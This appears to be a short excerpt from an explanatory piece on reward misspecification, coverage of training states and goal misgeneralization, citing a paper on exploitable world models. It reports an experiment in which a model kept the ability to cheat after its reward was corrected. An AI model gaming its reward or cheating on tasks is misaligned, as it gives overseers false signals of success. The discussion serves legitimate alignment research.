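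The exact check misses this mistake because it ignores states a policy never reaches in the model. Similarly, a coverage coefficient is infinite for a situation that occurs in use but never in training. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests treating the problem as a case of its theorem, with the training environment as the inaccurate world model. A designer can make going to the window suboptimal by adding rooms with dirt in other places to the model and to training. This only separates the intended goal from alternatives the designer has thought of.

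Correcting a faulty reward doesn't necessarily remove what a model has learned. Zhang describes an experiment by another team in which a model's cheating rate fell to 3% under a correct reward, but the model kept the ability to cheat.
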